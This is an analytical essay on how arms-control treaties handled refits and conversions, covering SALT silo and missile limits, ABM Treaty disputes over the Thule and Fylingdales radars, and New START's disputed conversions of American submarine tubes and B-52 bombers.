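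Three years later, the Soviet Union still had not accepted that reading. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains a November 1975 draft of SALT II, the follow-on treaty, with each side's preferred wording in brackets. The American text limited the increases in length and diameter to 15 percent in total, so a silo 10 percent wider could be only 5 percent deeper. The Soviet text kept the old phrase about "the dimensions" and the range of 10 to 15 percent.

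President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) let each side increase a silo's internal volume by up to 32 percent, through any combination of added width and depth. For example, a side could make a silo 14.9 percent wider, 32 percent deeper, or 10 percent wider and 9 percent deeper.

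The treaty gives no derivation for the 32 percent, but it is very probably the old 15 percent limit converted into volume. A silo's volume grows with the square of its diameter, so widening it by 15 percent adds about 32 percent (1.15² = 1.3225). That is the most the American draft of 1975 would have allowed, because a builder gains the most space by using the whole 15 percent on the diameter. A 10 percent increase in both diameter and depth comes close, but would round to 33 percent. If this derivation is right, the Americans got the limit on total volume they wanted, and the Soviets gained the freedom to dig more than 15 percent deeper.

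The treaty measured the increase from the silo's size on 26 May 1972, or on the day the silo became operational if that was later. Without this fixed starting point, two successive refits of 32 percent each could have enlarged a silo by 74 percent.

### The SS-19

By 1979 the limit on silo size had already failed to stop the Soviet Union from installing much larger missiles. In 1974 it began replacing its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19. According to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper, the SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 about 100, an increase of 45 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) describes the new missile as more than 60 percent larger, which does not fit the earlier figures. Even so, American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged any silo beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent.

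Some of the extra volume probably came from space that the SS-11 had left unused. Widening the SS-11 by 15 percent, in proportion to its silo, would have increased its volume from 69 to 91 cubic metres. The SS-19 was larger than that, so it either filled its silo more tightly or relied on the silo being both wider and deeper.

The Americans had tried to prevent this during the talks by proposing a dividing line between light and heavy missiles. One Heritage paper puts the line at 70 cubic metres and the other at 79, and either would have made the SS-19 heavy. According to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, the Soviets answered that no definition was necessary because both sides knew the difference.

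On the day of signing, the American delegation formally recorded its regret about this and declared that the United States would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, the SS-11. By that standard, the SS-19 was a heavy missile in a light missile's silo, which Article II prohibited.

Kissinger treated the declaration almost as if it were part of the agreement. That June he warned at a press briefing that the new relationship with Moscow would be at risk if anyone challenged "numbers about which we have left absolutely no doubt as to our interpretation". But in 1978 the State Department told the Senate that the SS-19's size was not a violation, because the Soviet delegation had made clear throughout the talks that it disagreed with the declaration.

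That is the sounder legal view, because one party's declaration can hardly bind another that has just refused to agree to the same definition. The critics had a better case on the purpose of Article II. If a light missile could grow by 45 percent and still count as light, the article protected the Americans from little except the SS-9 and its successors. The Nixon administration had also encouraged Congress to expect more protection, since Kissinger had told Congress that the limit on silo size backed up the ban on turning light missiles into heavy ones.

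The defence analyst Colin Gray, whom the 1978 paper quotes, pointed out another gap. The SS-19 fired its engines inside the silo, which requires space for the exhaust. In a cold launch, compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engines start, so the missile can fill more of the silo. Gray thought this could increase the usable diameter by up to half. At that limit, a missile of the same length could have 2.25 times the volume in an unchanged silo, far more than builders could gain by enlarging the silo within the rules.

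### More warheads in the same silos

The SS-19's warheads mattered even more than its size. By the usual account, an SS-11 could attack only one target. SALT II lists the SS-19 as tested with six independently targetable warheads, the smaller SS-17 with four, and the SS-18, which replaced the SS-9, with ten. If the Soviet Union refitted 100 SS-11 silos for SS-19s with six warheads each, the missiles in them could attack 600 targets instead of 100, but the silos would still count as 100 launchers under the Interim Agreement.

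This was the same step the United States had taken with Minuteman III, but the Soviet missiles were larger. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the US military chiefs at the SALT II talks and opposed the treaty, recalled that the Soviets had advantages of 3 to 1 in warheads and 3½ to 1 in throw-weight, which is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, decoys, and the equipment that aims and releases them. He said the Americans at first thought the number of Soviet warheads unimportant because American missiles were more accurate, but that the numbers mattered a great deal once the Soviets had caught up in accuracy.

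According to Rowny, the technological lead that had helped justify the unequal ceilings did not last. In 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that the agreement curbed the momentum of Soviet missile deployments. Two years later, the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of ICBM, three of them with MIRVs.

### How SALT II counted MIRVs

SALT II set the same ceilings for both sides. Each could have up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in total, and this limit was to fall to 2,250 during 1981. The treaty also set lower ceilings within that total for more capable weapons, including one of 820 on launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs.

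The treaty also defined a heavy ICBM as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. The heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19, so a missile that the United States had called heavy now set the upper limit for light ICBMs. The Soviet Union kept the gains from its refits, and the United States got a definite limit on further growth.

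To apply the ceiling of 820, each side had to know which of the other's silos held MIRVs. Satellites could not look inside the silos, but the United States and the Soviet Union could observe each other's flight tests. The negotiators therefore counted by type. Once a type of missile had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs. Every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 therefore counted, even though all three types had also flown with single warheads. Once a launcher had contained or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of its type also counted, except those used only for tests and training.

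The Soviet delegation, on instructions from its government, had rejected an American version of this rule in 1975. The rule can overstate what a country has, because an SS-19 carrying a single warhead still counts towards the MIRV ceiling. The Soviet Union accepted such an overcount at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile areas in Ukraine. The treaty counted every ICBM launcher in both areas towards the MIRV ceilings because, by the usual account, silos for SS-11s and SS-19s there looked too similar to tell apart.

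The treaty included rules meant to prevent the same problem in later refits. If a side converted a launcher or changed its main visible features, the outside of the launcher had to show whether it held a missile with MIRVs. A silo being converted to MIRVs counted against the lower ceiling as soon as the purpose of the work was clear. The two sides were to agree later on procedures for removing launchers from the MIRV count.

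SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the most that type had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. The treaty barred warheads lighter than those already tested on the type, so a side could not get around the cap by fitting smaller ones. Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads but carried no more than three in service, and the United States promised to keep it at three.

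Together, these rules set a high limit on the number of ICBM warheads. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper puts the Soviet allowance of heavy missiles at 313. If the Soviet Union had put ten warheads on each of those and six on each of the other 507 launchers allowed under the ceiling of 820, it would have had about 6,170 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs.

### When a modernised missile became a new type

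SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light, so the treaty needed a test to distinguish new types from modernised old ones. A missile counted as new if it differed from the ICBMs flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant (solid or liquid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

A single difference was enough to fail this test, which made it much stricter than the limit on silos. Increasing both length and diameter by 5 percent would raise a missile's volume by 16 percent, but its launch-weight still had to stay within 5 percent. The SS-19 could not have passed as a modernised SS-11, because its volume was 45 percent greater and so its length or diameter must have been more than 5 percent greater.

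The 5 percent margin also applied to decreases, with an exception for missiles that carried fewer warheads or decoys. But the test did not cover accuracy or explosive power. A country could install a much better guidance system without the missile counting as a new type, even though Rowny had worried about the number of Soviet warheads because of their accuracy.

A percentage test also needs a reliable starting figure. For the one permitted new type, the starting figures came from the twenty-fifth test launch, or from the last launch before deployment if that was earlier. For older types, the two sides had to rely on tests that could be more than a decade old. The shared database they agreed to keep recorded the number of weapons in each category but not the missiles' weights.

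### The SS-25

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one permitted new type. By the usual accounts, it began test flights of another missile, the SS-25, in February 1983. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, but the United States considered it a prohibited second new type.

The SS-25 and the SS-13 were alike in several of the respects that the treaty listed. Both had three stages, solid propellant and a single warhead, and both were about 21 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The two governments disagreed about throw-weight. President Reagan's reports to Congress in 1985 concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5 percent. The Soviets said that the difference was within 5 percent, and that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight by leaving out some of the equipment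 at the front of the missile.

The treaty's definition left some room for this argument. It counted devices for aiming a warhead as throw-weight, so the two sides could disagree about which parts of an old missile's front section to include.

Figures that the two governments exchanged for the START treaty of 1991 favour the American position. The usually cited throw-weights are 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, which is 67 percent more. The comparison is not exact, because START had its own definition of throw-weight. But to bring the SS-25 within 5 percent, the Soviets would have had to show that the SS-13's figure left out about 350 kilograms of equipment. The usual launch-weight figures, about 51 tonnes for the SS-13 and 45 for the SS-25, also differ by more than 5 percent, although the Americans complained mainly about throw-weight.

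The Reagan administration also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type of missile. For existing types with one warhead, the treaty required the warhead to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule was probably meant to stop a side from testing a missile with one small warhead and a lot of unused capacity, then adding more warheads later. The administration had data from only one test to support its claim that the SS-25 had broken the rule.

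The 5 percent test did not cover mobility, which was probably the most important improvement. The SS-13 stood in a silo, while the SS-25 travelled on a large truck, which made it much harder to find and destroy. A protocol to SALT II would have banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs, but only until the end of 1981. After that, the treaty allowed them as long as their launchers were counted.

The two governments could take such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that could discuss complaints but not rule on them. The Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* recounts that Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the United States never ratified it. Each government still said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did.

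Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken that commitment. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its nuclear forces on the SALT limits. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-25 in 1985 and kept it in service.

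## Rebuilt and reprogrammed radars under the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, on the same day as the Interim Agreement. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radars and sends interceptor missiles to destroy them. The treaty let each side defend two small areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one.

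The negotiators could limit interceptors and launchers by number. Radars were harder to limit because both countries also relied on large radars to warn them of an attack, and a radar that can see warheads coming may be able to help shoot them down. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes a 1970 statement in which American negotiators said that a Soviet warning radar, known in the West as Hen House, had "a significant ABM potential". The treaty therefore distinguished ABM radars from warning radars mainly by what their owners built them for and how they tested them.

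### When a warning radar became an ABM radar

Article II defined an ABM radar as one that its owner built and deployed for missile defence, or one "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Under the second part of the definition, testing a single radar could turn every radar of that type into an ABM radar. SALT II later applied a similar type rule to missiles with several warheads. Article II also covered components under overhaul, repair or conversion, so an owner could not remove a radar from the count by starting work on it.

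Apart from test ranges, ABM radars could stand only inside the permitted defended areas. For all other radars, Article VI made two rules:

- Neither side could give them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or test them in an ABM mode.
- Neither side could deploy radars "in the future" for early warning, except on the periphery of its national territory and facing outward.

A radar on the border facing outward can detect an attack early, but does little to defend cities or missile silos in the interior. According to the State Department's article-by-article analysis, the treaty did not restrict systems for air defence or space tracking as such, but prohibited testing or converting them to perform an ABM role.

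The treaty did not define a test "in an ABM mode". The two governments agreed a definition in 1978, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* summarises. A radar had been tested in an ABM mode if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or if it tracked the missile alongside another radar that was doing both. The governments added that a missile passing through a warning radar's view did not count as a test, because this happened whenever either country flew one overhead.

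These rules required each side to know the purpose and history of the other's radars. In 1975 the Soviet Union suggested that Cobra Dane, a large American radar in the Aleutian Islands, was an illegal ABM radar, partly because many of its electronic parts had come from a production line for an American ABM radar. The United States answered that Cobra Dane was there to observe Soviet missile tests, which the treaty allowed. Russia made a similar complaint in April 2000 about Globus-2, a radar under construction at Vardo in Norway. American officials said it would track objects in space, but Russia replied that the same radar had been used in ABM tests in the United States.

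Article VII of the treaty permitted "modernization and replacement of ABM systems or their components", subject to the treaty's other provisions. Its wording did not mention early-warning radars. The negotiators prohibited some specific improvements to ABM equipment, such as modifying a deployed launcher to fire more than one interceptor at a time, but they did not list any prohibited improvements to early-warning radars.

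Before the treaty, the United States had warning radars at Thule in Greenland and at Fylingdales in northern England. Neither place is on the periphery of American territory, but both radars were exempt because the location rule applied only to radars deployed "in the future". The treaty did not record what the two radars could do in 1972 or specify how much the United States could alter them before the rule applied.

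### From dishes to phased arrays

In 1972 the radars at Thule and Fylingdales used large reflectors and rotating dishes. In July 1983 the US Air Force hired Raytheon to install a phased array at Thule, which began operating in 1987. Work on a similar radar at Fylingdales ran from 1988 to 1992. A phased array is a flat face covered with thousands of small antennas. It can redirect its beam within milliseconds, without moving any part, by adjusting the timing of the signal at each antenna. It can therefore track many objects at almost the same time, which missile defence requires. The Thule radar had two faces, each with 2,560 modules for sending and receiving. The Fylingdales radar had three faces and covered every direction.

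The treaty's drafters had singled out this technology. In an agreed statement, the two sides promised not to deploy phased-array radars above a certain "potential", which they defined as average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. The limit was three million. The antenna faces at Thule and Fylingdales are 25.6 metres across and emit an average of 255 kilowatts each:

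255,000 × π × 12.8² ≈ 131 million

That is about 44 times the limit. The statement exempted ABM radars in permitted places, radars for space tracking or verification, and early-warning radars that complied with Article VI. Thule and Fylingdales also tracked objects in space, but both governments agreed that their main purpose was early warning. The legality of the new radars therefore depended on Article VI and its words "in the future".

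The United States argued that it was modernising two existing warning radars. It said the work was intended to improve their reliability and operation and did not alter their capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* (2000). The British government supported this position. Lord Trefgarne, a minister, told the House of Lords that the treaty did not prohibit modernising existing early-warning radars, and that Fylingdales had its radar long before 1972 (Hansard, February 1986).

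The work made the sites easier to run. The Los Angeles Times article *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos* reported that the new radar at Thule needed 13 people per shift, down from 26 for the old one. But the claim that capabilities stayed the same is hard to accept, since the new radar could follow many targets at once and a dish cannot. American officials could more plausibly say that the radars' job had not changed.

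The Soviet Foreign Ministry protested on 24 July 1987 that Thule was a qualitatively new radar, which the treaty prohibited outside American territory. It also warned that the radar could become part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a nationwide missile defence. Some American critics agreed. One of them, Schwartz, said in the 1986 *Christian Science Monitor* article *Updating radars violates treaty* that these were whole new radars, because the Pentagon planned to scrap the existing equipment. He added that phased arrays were potential ABM components, and that Article IX barred both countries from deploying such components abroad.

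The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control* compared the American argument to the old joke about grandfather's axe, which is still his axe after two new handles and a new head. It argued that the Pentagon had turned the axe into a chainsaw, and that the treaty banned chainsaws. The piece also wrongly claimed that the new radar at Fylingdales would be miles from the old ones, when it was in fact built near them.

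The chainsaw comparison fits the legal problem fairly well. The treaty set no size limit for the category that included the old dishes, but it prohibited large phased arrays except in listed cases. Changing a dish into a large phased array therefore looks more like a conversion than a refit. The Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of American policy experts, argued similarly in 1986 that permission to modernise did not automatically allow a move into a category with different restrictions, just as it would not let a country replace a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one.

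In April 1980 the Air Force told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. The treaty's American negotiators disagreed about the new radars. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, considered them probable violations, while Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation, defended them. John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale from zero for full compliance to 100 for the clearest possible violation.

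The American position was stronger when judged by the treaty's purpose. Fischer (1993), in *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*, argued that the United States wanted better data on an attack in progress because its plans for fighting a nuclear war required it. He thought the radar was unlikely to be of much use to a missile defence and that the modernisation did not violate the spirit of the treaty. A radar in Greenland or Yorkshire is thousands of kilometres from most of the American cities that a defence would protect. Fischer's judgment about missile defence did not hold up, however, because the United States later made both radars part of one.

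### Whether the two governments settled the dispute

The Congressional Research Service says the two countries "addressed and resolved this issue" in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that also handled complaints under SALT. It cites no source, and other accounts describe a dispute that continued for years and then faded.

The Soviet Union began raising the matter privately in the autumn of 1983. A few months earlier, the United States had discovered a large Soviet phased array under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. In 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work there if the United States stopped work at Thule and gave up its plans for Fylingdales. The United States refused. Britain told the Soviet Union that Fylingdales and Krasnoyarsk were not comparable, again because Fylingdales had a warning radar before the treaty (Hansard,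 October 1986).

The British were right on this point. Krasnoyarsk could not be described as a modernised version of an older radar, and its location clearly broke the rule. But the proposed trade shows how an exemption for installed equipment can look unfair to a country that has no comparable equipment. The United States could put a modern radar in Greenland because it already had an obsolete one there, while the Soviet Union was not allowed to fill a gap in its own coverage with a radar inside Siberia.

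At the August 1988 treaty review, the two sides were still arguing and, unlike at the two previous reviews, failed to agree on a joint statement. The Soviet delegation repeated its complaint about Thule and Fylingdales. Instructions from that year, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, told the American delegation to reject any deal that traded Krasnoyarsk for the dismantling of the two radars. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate Krasnoyarsk without preconditions. By February 1990 Soviet ministers were asking only for inspections. The United States agreed that month to let Soviet experts visit Thule and Fylingdales, and construction at Fylingdales continued.

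The Nuclear Threat Initiative's year-by-year chronology records the 1988 complaint but no settlement. There may have been one, since the commission worked in private. The commission had reportedly agreed that a country could modernise an ABM site by building a new radar to replace an old one, and the United States used this idea to defend the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. But that agreement concerned ABM radars, which were subject to separate limits. On the available evidence, it is safer to say that the Soviets stopped pressing the complaint than that it was settled.

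### The plan of 2000

By 2000 the Clinton administration was considering a National Missile Defense system with 100 interceptors in Alaska, meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. The plan gave five existing warning radars a new role. Two were at Thule and Fylingdales, and the other three, a slightly smaller type called PAVE PAWS, were in Alaska, California and Massachusetts.

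In the planned system, satellites would detect a launch and direct a warning radar towards the missile. The radar would track the missile and send its position and velocity to a command centre, which could launch an interceptor. A more precise radar would take over the tracking, and the interceptor's own sensor would guide it through the last part of its flight. Good early tracking would let the defenders fire, check whether they had hit the warhead, and fire again if they had missed.

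The administration said about 80% of the equipment at the sites would remain in use. Raytheon would replace the computers, displays and communications with commercial equipment. It would also rewrite the software in seven stages so that the radar could find small objects near the horizon and distinguish warheads from other objects. The main new radar hardware was the exciter-receiver, which generates the outgoing signal and decodes the echo.

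The new exciter-receiver could handle a wider band of frequencies at one time. This matters because a radar measures distance by timing echoes, and a signal with a wider bandwidth lets it separate echoes that arrive closer together. The smallest difference in distance that it can distinguish, called its range resolution, is

range resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A bandwidth of 1 megahertz (MHz) gives a range resolution of 150 metres, and 30 MHz gives 5 metres. The radars operated between 420 and 450 MHz, so they could use at most 30 MHz without moving to other frequencies. The Congressional Research Service compared the radars before and after the planned work.

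| | PAVE PAWS | Thule and Fylingdales | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power per face | 150 kW | 255 kW | Same |
| Antenna diameter | 22.1 m | 25.6 m | Same |
| Operating frequency | 420–450 MHz | 420–450 MHz | Same |
| Bandwidth when searching | 0.1 MHz | 0.3–0.6 MHz | Up to 30 MHz |
| Bandwidth when tracking | 1 MHz | 5–10 MHz | Up to 30 MHz |
| Range resolution when searching | 1,500 m | 250–500 m | 5 m at best |
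| Range resolution when tracking | 150 m | 15–30 m | 5 m at best |

The upgrade would make tracking three to six times finer in range at Thule and Fylingdales, and could make it 30 times finer at the PAVE PAWS sites. It would not improve tracking across the beam at any of the radars. The beam is about two degrees wide, so it covers 70 kilometres or more at a distance of 2,000 kilometres. The radars could therefore track only a few warheads accurately, and only if the decoys with them were simple. The administration used this to argue that the upgrade suited a limited defence and would not help against a large Russian attack.

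The upgrade would not have shown up in the treaty's own measure of a radar, which was power multiplied by antenna area. It was also a small part of the whole system's cost: the administration put it at $1.2 billion for all five radars, or 4% of a programme of about $30 billion.

### Why the smaller upgrade needed an amendment

The Clinton administration accepted that its plan was inconsistent with the treaty. Article VI prohibited giving warning radars a missile-defence capability, and Article IX prohibited ABM components on foreign territory. Russia could also argue, as the Soviet Union had, that the work created new warning radars where the treaty forbade them.

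In January 2000 American officials proposed a protocol that would let both countries use warning radars "in existence on December 1, 1999" to perform ABM functions for a limited national defence. This would have been another exemption for installed equipment, with a new cut-off date, but it explicitly allowed the radars to change role. The Americans also offered exchanges of information, demonstrations and inspections. Russia refused to negotiate specific amendments.

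| | Rebuilding in the 1980s | Plan of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | New antennas and electronics | About 80% of the equipment kept |
| Power × antenna area | Far above the phased-array limit | Unchanged |
| Change visible from outside | Yes | No |
| Stated role | Early warning, as before | Early warning and missile defence |
| American view of the treaty | Already allowed | Amendment needed |

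Washington thus defended the larger rebuilding as legal and conceded that the smaller one was not. The two positions are consistent if legality depends on a radar's role. By that test, replacing a radar's antennas is only a refit if its role stays the same, but changing its role is a conversion even if only the software is new. A rule based on the amount of new hardware would have given the opposite result in both cases.

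In a footnote, the Congressional Research Service said it was not clear that the upgrades alone would violate the treaty if the United States kept using the radars only for early warning. The answer depends on which part of Article VI one applies. A radar used only for early warning would comply with the ban on testing in an ABM mode. But the article also prohibited giving a radar ABM capabilities, whether or not they were used, and the same document describes the change in capabilities as "arguably prohibited".

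A defender of the upgrade could answer that a radar cannot counter a missile without a link to the command centre that launches the interceptors. If the United States had installed the new exciter-receiver without that link and its software, the radar would arguably have lacked the capability that the treaty prohibited. Russia would have had great difficulty checking this, since nothing on the outside of the building would have changed.

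American officials had already made this kind of argument about other sensors, and they later made it about some missile launchers in Europe, which they said lacked the software to fire offensive missiles. In 1988 they told Congress that an infrared telescope mounted on a Boeing 767 could not replace an ABM radar, partly because it could not continuously track an uncooperative target. The following year they announced an upgrade to add that ability. They also said that the first of a planned series of warning satellites would comply with the treaty because its computers and communications were too weak for missile defence. A missing ability offers little reassurance if the owner can add it later and the other side cannot detect the change.

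A joint test would have been easier to detect. Under the 1978 definition, a warning radar was being tested in an ABM mode if it tracked a target missile alongside an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Even if only the upgraded radar in California had undergone such a test, the type rule might have made the radars at Thule and Fylingdales count as ABM radars too, and the treaty banned ABM radars on foreign soil.

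### The withdrawal and the upgrades that followed

The testing rule was restricting American plans by the summer of 2001. In July the Pentagon's compliance group warned that planned tests could violate the treaty, including one that would use ABM and non-ABM radars together. On 13 December President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the required six months' notice.

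The United States still needed permission from Britain and Denmark, which hosted the radars. In 2000 a House of Commons committee had warned Washington not to assume "unqualified cooperation". The Danish government had said it wanted the use of Thule to comply with international agreements in force, an obstacle that disappeared when the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *Greenland Radar Cleared for U.S. Missile Defense*, the Danish parliament approved the upgrade unanimously, about 18 months after the American request.

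The radar at Beale Air Force Base in California finished its upgrade first, in 2005, according to *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Fylingdales followed in 2007 and Thule in 2009. In a missile-defence test in 2006, the Beale radar tracked a target and passed the data to other parts of the system. CSIS describes the upgraded radars as nearly identical to the old ones in technical capability, except for hardware and software that let them communicate with the interceptor system.

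The work at Thule took two years and left the radar's exterior unchanged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Upgraded Thule Radar Operational*. *Team overcomes major challenges to upgrade key radar site* (Paone, 2011), an Air Force account, reports that the team assembled the new equipment in one 31-hour stretch because the radar had to keep scanning for missiles during the project. The engineers also replaced all of the radar's software, which was written in JOVIAL, an old military programming language. The radar could then detect smaller objects from farther away and report on them sooner and more accurately, with the same radiated power.

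An engineer on the project told Paone that the upgrade exploited "inherent capabilities of the original radar design". That design was the 1987 phased array, which American officials had defended as a more reliable version of the old dishes. They may have been truthful about how they intended to use it, but the array gave Thule most of the hardware a missile-defence radar needed. The Soviet Union had objected to it for that reason 22 years before the radar took on that role.

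## Launchers kept out of the count by conversion or missing software

A state can lower its count by removing an ability from hardware it keeps. The United States did this under New START by disabling some submarine launch tubes and stripping the nuclear equipment from some bombers. It also said that its missile launchers in Romania and Poland fell outside a ban on cruise-missile launchers because they lacked the software and equipment to fire such missiles. In both cases, Russia objected that the United States could restore the ability.

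### How a launcher left the count under New START

New START capped warheads and also limited each side to 800 launchers and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, deployed or not. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, this limit was meant to stop either side from "breaking out" of the treaty by keeping a reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly arm.

The owner could remove an item from the total by eliminating or converting it. To eliminate a bomber, the owner cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, and left the pieces in the open for 60 days so that satellites could see them. The cuts had to be "at a location obviously not an assembly joint", according to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty. That prevented an owner from unbolting a wing and putting it back later.

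A converted item could stay in service for other purposes, but its owner had to make it incapable of launching strategic missiles or carrying nuclear weapons, using a procedure whose results the other side could confirm. For a submarine tube, the protocol let the owner make the tube too short or too narrow for the owner's smallest submarine missile, remove parts needed for a launch, or develop its own procedure.

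The owner then had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and make every converted submarine or bomber available for inspection for 30 days. If the other side questioned a new procedure, the two governments would discuss it in a joint commission. Under the American interpretation, the owner could keep using the procedure in the meantime.

The Congressional Research Service called these rules "far less demanding" than those of the original START treaty. Russia was partly responsible, because it had complained about the cost of the START procedures, according to analyst Pavel Podvig's article *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018).

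### The American tubes and bombers

In 2014 the United States had 886 launchers and bombers, 86 more than the treaty would allow from February 2018. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014) reported a plan to disable four of the 24 tubes on each of the Navy's 14 Trident submarines. That would remove 56 from the count, leaving it 30 over the limit. The Air Force now has 30 B-52H bombers that can carry only conventional weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, which is enough to account for the remaining 30.

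| | 2014 | After the conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III launchers | 454 | 454 |
| Trident II tubes | 336 | 280 |
| B-2 and B-52 bombers | 96 | 66 |
| Total | 886 | 800 |

The United States could therefore get from 886 to 800 without destroying anything. As Podvig understood it, the Navy removed the submarines' gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the tube covers shut. On the B-52s, the Air Force removed the switch that enables the nuclear weapons' codes, along with its connection box. It put a plate where the switch had been, removed the cable connectors and capped the loose wires. Russia's complaint covered 41 converted B-52s instead of 30, and the other 11 were probably in storage.

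### Russia's objections

In February 2018, when the limits took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the United States had met them partly by "unilaterally excluding" 56 tubes and 41 bombers, as TASS reported. Russia also disputed four silos that the Americans used for training. It was still complaining in May 2021, when it claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit (The New Daily, 2021). The American government replied that it was in full compliance and stood by its procedures.

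Russia objected that the United States could reverse the changes and that Russia could not confirm them. In a December 2018 letter to American lawmakers, described in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), Russia acknowledged that its inspectors had seen the first converted bomber and the altered tubes on the submarine *West Virginia*. But it said it could not verify that the other 40 bombers had been converted in the same way.

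The United States answered that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled. Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because a right to confirm the results implies that Russia must agree the procedure works. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. After a correspondent pointed him to the protocol's list of procedures, he added that Russia's case might be weaker than he had thought, because the list included removing a gas generator.

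The United States had the better argument about the text, but Russia had a good argument about the purpose of the limit. An empty, working tube counted towards the 800 because its owner could load a missile into it, but the same tube without a gas generator did not, even though the owner only had to install a new one and unbolt the cover before loading the missile. If the limit was meant to restrict reserves, it arguably should have covered tubes that the Navy could reopen.

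If the United States had accepted the Russian position, it would have had to give up 101 other launchers. Schneider (2023), a critic of the treaty, estimated in *The Death of the New START Treaty* that this would mean losing several Trident submarines and most of the nuclear bombers, or making a comparable cut in land-based missiles. That estimate is about right, since the 56 disputed tubes equal the working tubes on nearly three submarines, and the 41 disputed bombers equal 62% of the 66 that still counted.

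The United States had stopped counting the four training silos without altering them. The old START treaty counted them as training launchers, but New START defined a launcher as something intended or used to contain, prepare and launch a missile. The United States said its training silos did not fit that definition. Podvig largely agreed, though he thought the Americans should show why silos they had once counted were no longer launchers. He noted that one of the bases had offered the public a tour of its training silo, so a Russian visit should have been easy to arrange.

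The United States offered a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to make the B-52s nuclear-capable again, and a closer look at the steel plates sealing the tubes. Russia called these offers "a step in the right direction" but asked for more. In the same letter, Russia gave a similar assurance about its own upgraded Tu-22M3M. The Americans wanted to know whether the plane might qualify as a heavy bomber, and Russia replied that it had no plans to give it in-flight refuelling or longer-range weapons.

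### How the dispute stood when the treaty expired

The two governments never settled the dispute. In 2017 they considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but according to Podvig "something didn't work out". They extended the treaty anyway in February 2021.

By then the American argument about inspections had a practical problem, because the pandemic had stopped inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In response, the United States stopped sending updated data that March and notices about changes in the status of its launchers that June, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Russia therefore could not use inspections or notifications to check whether the 56 tubes were still disabled.

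The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued that day, still listed the unsatisfactory implementation of "certain aspects" of the treaty as one of Russia's reasons for suspending it. Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reported that President Trump did not take up the offer.

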